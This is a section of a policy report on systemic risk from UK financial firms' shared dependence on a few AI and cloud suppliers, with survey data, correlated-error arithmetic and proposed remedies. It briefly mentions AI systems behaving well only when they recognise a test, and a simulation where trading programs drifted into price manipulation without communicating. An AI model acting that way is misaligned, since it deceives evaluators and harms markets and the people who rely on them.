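The best figures on dependence come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another British regulator, run every two years. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms answered the latest survey, published in October 2026, and 105 completed the full version. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) gives further results.

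| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Same share among the systems firms rate most important | – | 35% | 53% |

The regulators warn that different firms answered each time, so part of the change may be due to who replied. The ten firms with the most AI systems also accounted for 43 percent of all systems reported, so a few large banks can change these shares considerably.

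The three largest cloud suppliers, which rent out computing power over the internet, accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud suppliers that firms named, while the top three model suppliers accounted for only 44 percent of the model suppliers named. The two cloud figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

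*2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a worldwide survey by the University of Cambridge and several international bodies, found that 76 percent of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57 percent from Google, 35 percent from Anthropic and 15 percent from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. These shares add up to far more than 100 percent, so many firms use more than one supplier. At least a third must use both OpenAI and Google (76 + 57 − 100). But a firm may use two suppliers for different jobs, in which case neither can replace the other at short notice.

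The Cambridge survey also covered 130 regulatory authorities, which provides a check on Danielsson's claim about supervisors. OpenAI was their most common supplier too, at 48 percent, but 24 percent used no such models. Supervisors now rely on the same suppliers as the firms, though not yet to the same extent.

In the British survey, 24 percent of firms reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built themselves. Wraight adds that 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead. Investors in CDOs similarly relied on ratings, although a bank can at least test an AI model before using it.

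Few firms let AI trade. Of the firms that completed the full British survey, 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades.

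A shared fault may therefore be more likely to appear first in software than in trading. Garvey and colleagues found that writing software was the financial industry's most mature use of AI, and that 42 percent of firms had fully deployed it. They also found that AI now produces code too quickly for people to review it all by hand. If one popular model tends to leave the same security hole in its code, hundreds of banks could have that hole, and a similar model checking the code might miss it.

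None of these published figures shows which version of a model a firm uses, which decisions depend on it, or how long the firm could manage without it. They also cannot fully show indirect dependence. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that thousands of companies use AI models that trace back to a very small number of providers, and that employees may use AI inside ordinary software without knowing it. A bank that buys fraud detection from one company and customer service from another may be relying on the same model for both.

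Regulators have more power over cloud suppliers than over most model developers. Britain's Treasury has designated the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties", which lets regulators oversee the services they provide to the financial system. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

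### A stopped supplier and a shared mistake

Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, defended the new regime by saying that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". One such failure occurred in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty software update. The update brought down millions of Windows computers worldwide, and people had to repair each one by hand, according to Cecchetti and colleagues (who misdate it to 2025).

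Everyone affected knew at once that something had failed and soon learned which company was responsible. A bank that had protected half of its computers with a rival product could have kept that half running.

Suppose instead that a popular language model starts to underestimate the risk of one kind of business loan. Every computer keeps working and the answers look normal. A bank that compares its assessment with that of another lender using the same model finds that they agree. The banks may not discover the mistake until borrowers default, perhaps years after the loans were made.

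A second supplier also protects much better against an outage than against a shared mistake. If two suppliers are each unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, a customer of both will have neither for about half a minute a year. That figure is too low if both suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company. The study by Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.4 between different models. At that correlation, two models that are each wrong in 5 percent of cases are both wrong in about 2.2 percent of cases, almost nine times as often as if their errors were independent.

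### The three questions from 2008

Growing dependence on AI is visible, as the credit boom was. Successive surveys by official bodies show that more firms use AI and that outside suppliers provide more of the most important systems. But nobody can say how often such a build-up ends badly, because AI has no history like the decades of credit booms that Greenwood and colleagues studied. A supervisor who sees these figures rise therefore has no tested threshold for acting.

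Joint failure is easier to measure for AI models than it was for mortgage securities, because researchers can run the models repeatedly on invented cases. The formula for the standard error of an estimated correlation gives a rough idea of the advantage. With a ρ of 0.20 and seven five-year periods of bond defaults, the standard error was almost 0.09. It would be about 0.007 if researchers could run a large number of models through 1,000 unrelated scenarios.

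That precision would apply only to situations like those tested. Someone still has to imagine the right disaster and take it seriously. Lehman's analysts described the right one in their meltdown scenario but did not take it seriously. Testing is also less reliable for the systems Christiano worried about, because a system that behaved well only for its own advantage might do so in any test it recognised.

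Shared dependence is only partly visible. Surveys show which suppliers are popular, but supervisors would need to know which important decisions rest on the same model. That information has not been collected, although many firms could provide it for the systems they run themselves, and regulators could require the firms' suppliers to provide it for the rest.

### How models differ from mortgages

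A lender with a million bad mortgages has to renegotiate them one at a time, but an AI company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer within hours. This is an advantage over 2008, but someone has to notice the fault first, and the repair does not undo loans or trades that firms have already made. The company also cannot recall a model customers have downloaded. And if Cecchetti and colleagues are right about how people react to flaws, announcing the repair could start a rush to sell.

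The same central control lets one bad change damage every copy at once. A model's behaviour can change overnight, whereas the risk of a pool of mortgages changed gradually with the economy. A supplier can limit the damage by releasing each update to a few customers first, but this works only if the fault appears quickly. Updates also make measurements go out of date, so an error correlation that researchers measured in March may not hold for the version banks use in June.

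Models can also respond to one another. Danielsson describes how one bank's system might withdraw money and so move prices, and how other systems might respond to the price change as news and follow. If the systems keep learning from the market, each one's actions become training data for the others. The article in 凤凰网 mentions a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs gradually began to manipulate prices without communicating. Researchers who test models one at a time would miss such effects. These chain reactions are only partly new, since forced sales by one firm also caused losses and further sales at others in 2007 and 2008.

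Firms had also bought mortgage securities with borrowed money, so the securities' failure destroyed capital directly. A model's mistake causes losses only when someone acts on it. A thousand firms could receive the same bad advice with little harm if they had plenty of capital or used the advice only for small decisions. The number of firms that use a model is therefore a poor measure of danger unless we also know roughly how much money depends on its answers.

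### When similarity helps

Similar judgements by AI systems are an advantage when they are right. The AI traders in the experiment by Ross and colleagues kept prices close to the assets' true value as long as their information was good. Danielsson makes the same point about bank runs, arguing that if the systems that manage banks' cash all rate a shock as minor, they will hold their assets or even buy more, and the shock will fade.

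Whether a shared model makes a bank run less likely depends on what the model replaces. Suppose a false rumour spreads about a sound bank with 100 large depositors, and the bank fails if more than 30 withdraw their money.

| How the depositors decide | Chance that each one wrongly withdraws | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | 98% |
| Independently | 20% | Under 1% |
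| All follow one model | 5% | 5% |

The model is much better than independent depositors who are wrong 40 percent of the time. But independent depositors who are wrong 20 percent of the time are safer for the bank than the model, even though each is four times as likely as the model to make a mistake. The bank survives their mistakes because only about 20 of them withdraw, whereas all 100 depositors withdraw when the model is wrong.

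Depositors watch one another in a real panic, so they are far from independent and the second row is too optimistic about them. Danielsson expects AI to steady markets after small shocks but make large shocks worse. When survival is at stake, the first to sell gets the best price, and an AI system that predicts official help will arrive too late has more reason to sell at once. Danielsson thinks such selling could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours.

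### The proposed remedies

| Remedy | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing groups of models together | Can joint failure be measured? | Someone has to think of the right cases |
| Registers of dependence | Can anyone see shared dependence? Repeated registers also show the build-up | A list of suppliers does not show whether their models err alike |
| Stress tests of many firms | Can anyone see shared dependence, and what would it cost? | The results do not show how likely the failure is |
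| Deliberate variety | None; it aims to reduce the risk | Different models still share many errors |

The Bank of England has begun to test AI systems in groups. In Project Logos, which it runs jointly with the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. Such tests can reveal reactions that no test of a single model would show. They would be more useful if regulators could include the models, instructions and data that firms use. Test writers should also avoid relying on a model under test to invent the cases, because it may leave out situations it handles badly.

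Partial records of dependence already exist. Since 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. To find shared mistakes, a register would also have to record the underlying model and its version, the decisions it affects and what the firm would use in its place. Collecting this information would burden small firms, and the register could help an attacker find the best target. Regulators could start with the largest firms and their most important systems, which are only about 7 percent of the systems in the British survey.

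Most of the stress tests now under way deal with attacks and outages. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and disruption. In October 2026 an industry group rehearsed the disruption of a global cloud supplier. These exercises help firms prepare for another outage like CrowdStrike's, but a firm could pass them all and still make the same lending mistake as its rivals.

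The Bank's system-wide exercises, which examine how many firms' reactions to a shock affect one another, may come closer. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, reports that officials are discussing making AI the subject of the next exercise, partly because they worry that trading agents would respond to stress in similar ways. They had not decided by October. The Bank could run such a test without first knowing the error correlation. It could ask every firm to assume that its main model had been wrong in the same direction for three months, then report how much it would lose, how it would find out and what it would sell.

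Cecchetti and colleagues propose measures that would limit the damage even if all three questions stayed unanswered. Regulators could require more capital and ready cash, and exchanges could halt trading more readily when prices move too fast. They also suggest giving AI suppliers a financial stake in how their products perform. The evidence from 2008 gives reason to expect less from this last measure, because people who sincerely trust a product will gladly accept a stake in it.

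They also want supervisors to build their own AI systems rather than depend on the industry's assurances, as supervisors did with complex derivatives before 2008. This would address Danielsson's worry about shared blind spots if supervisors did not start from the same underlying models as the banks.

The most direct remedy is deliberate variety. The Gradient Institute recommends combining different models with human review and rule-based checks, though it acknowledges that this may make each agent less consistent or efficient. Human review and rule-based checks probably help more than using different models, since models from different companies make so many of the same mistakes.

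Using several models within each firm can also make firms more alike, as diversification did for the two banks that split their money between the same two assets. If three banks each use a different model, and each model is wrong 10 percent of the time with independent errors, all three banks are wrong together only 0.1 percent of the time. If every bank instead follows the majority vote of the three models, each is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time, but all three are wrong whenever one is. Each bank has good reason to prefer the vote because it lowers its own error rate. Only a supervisor who can see all three banks would notice that joint failure had become 28 times as likely.
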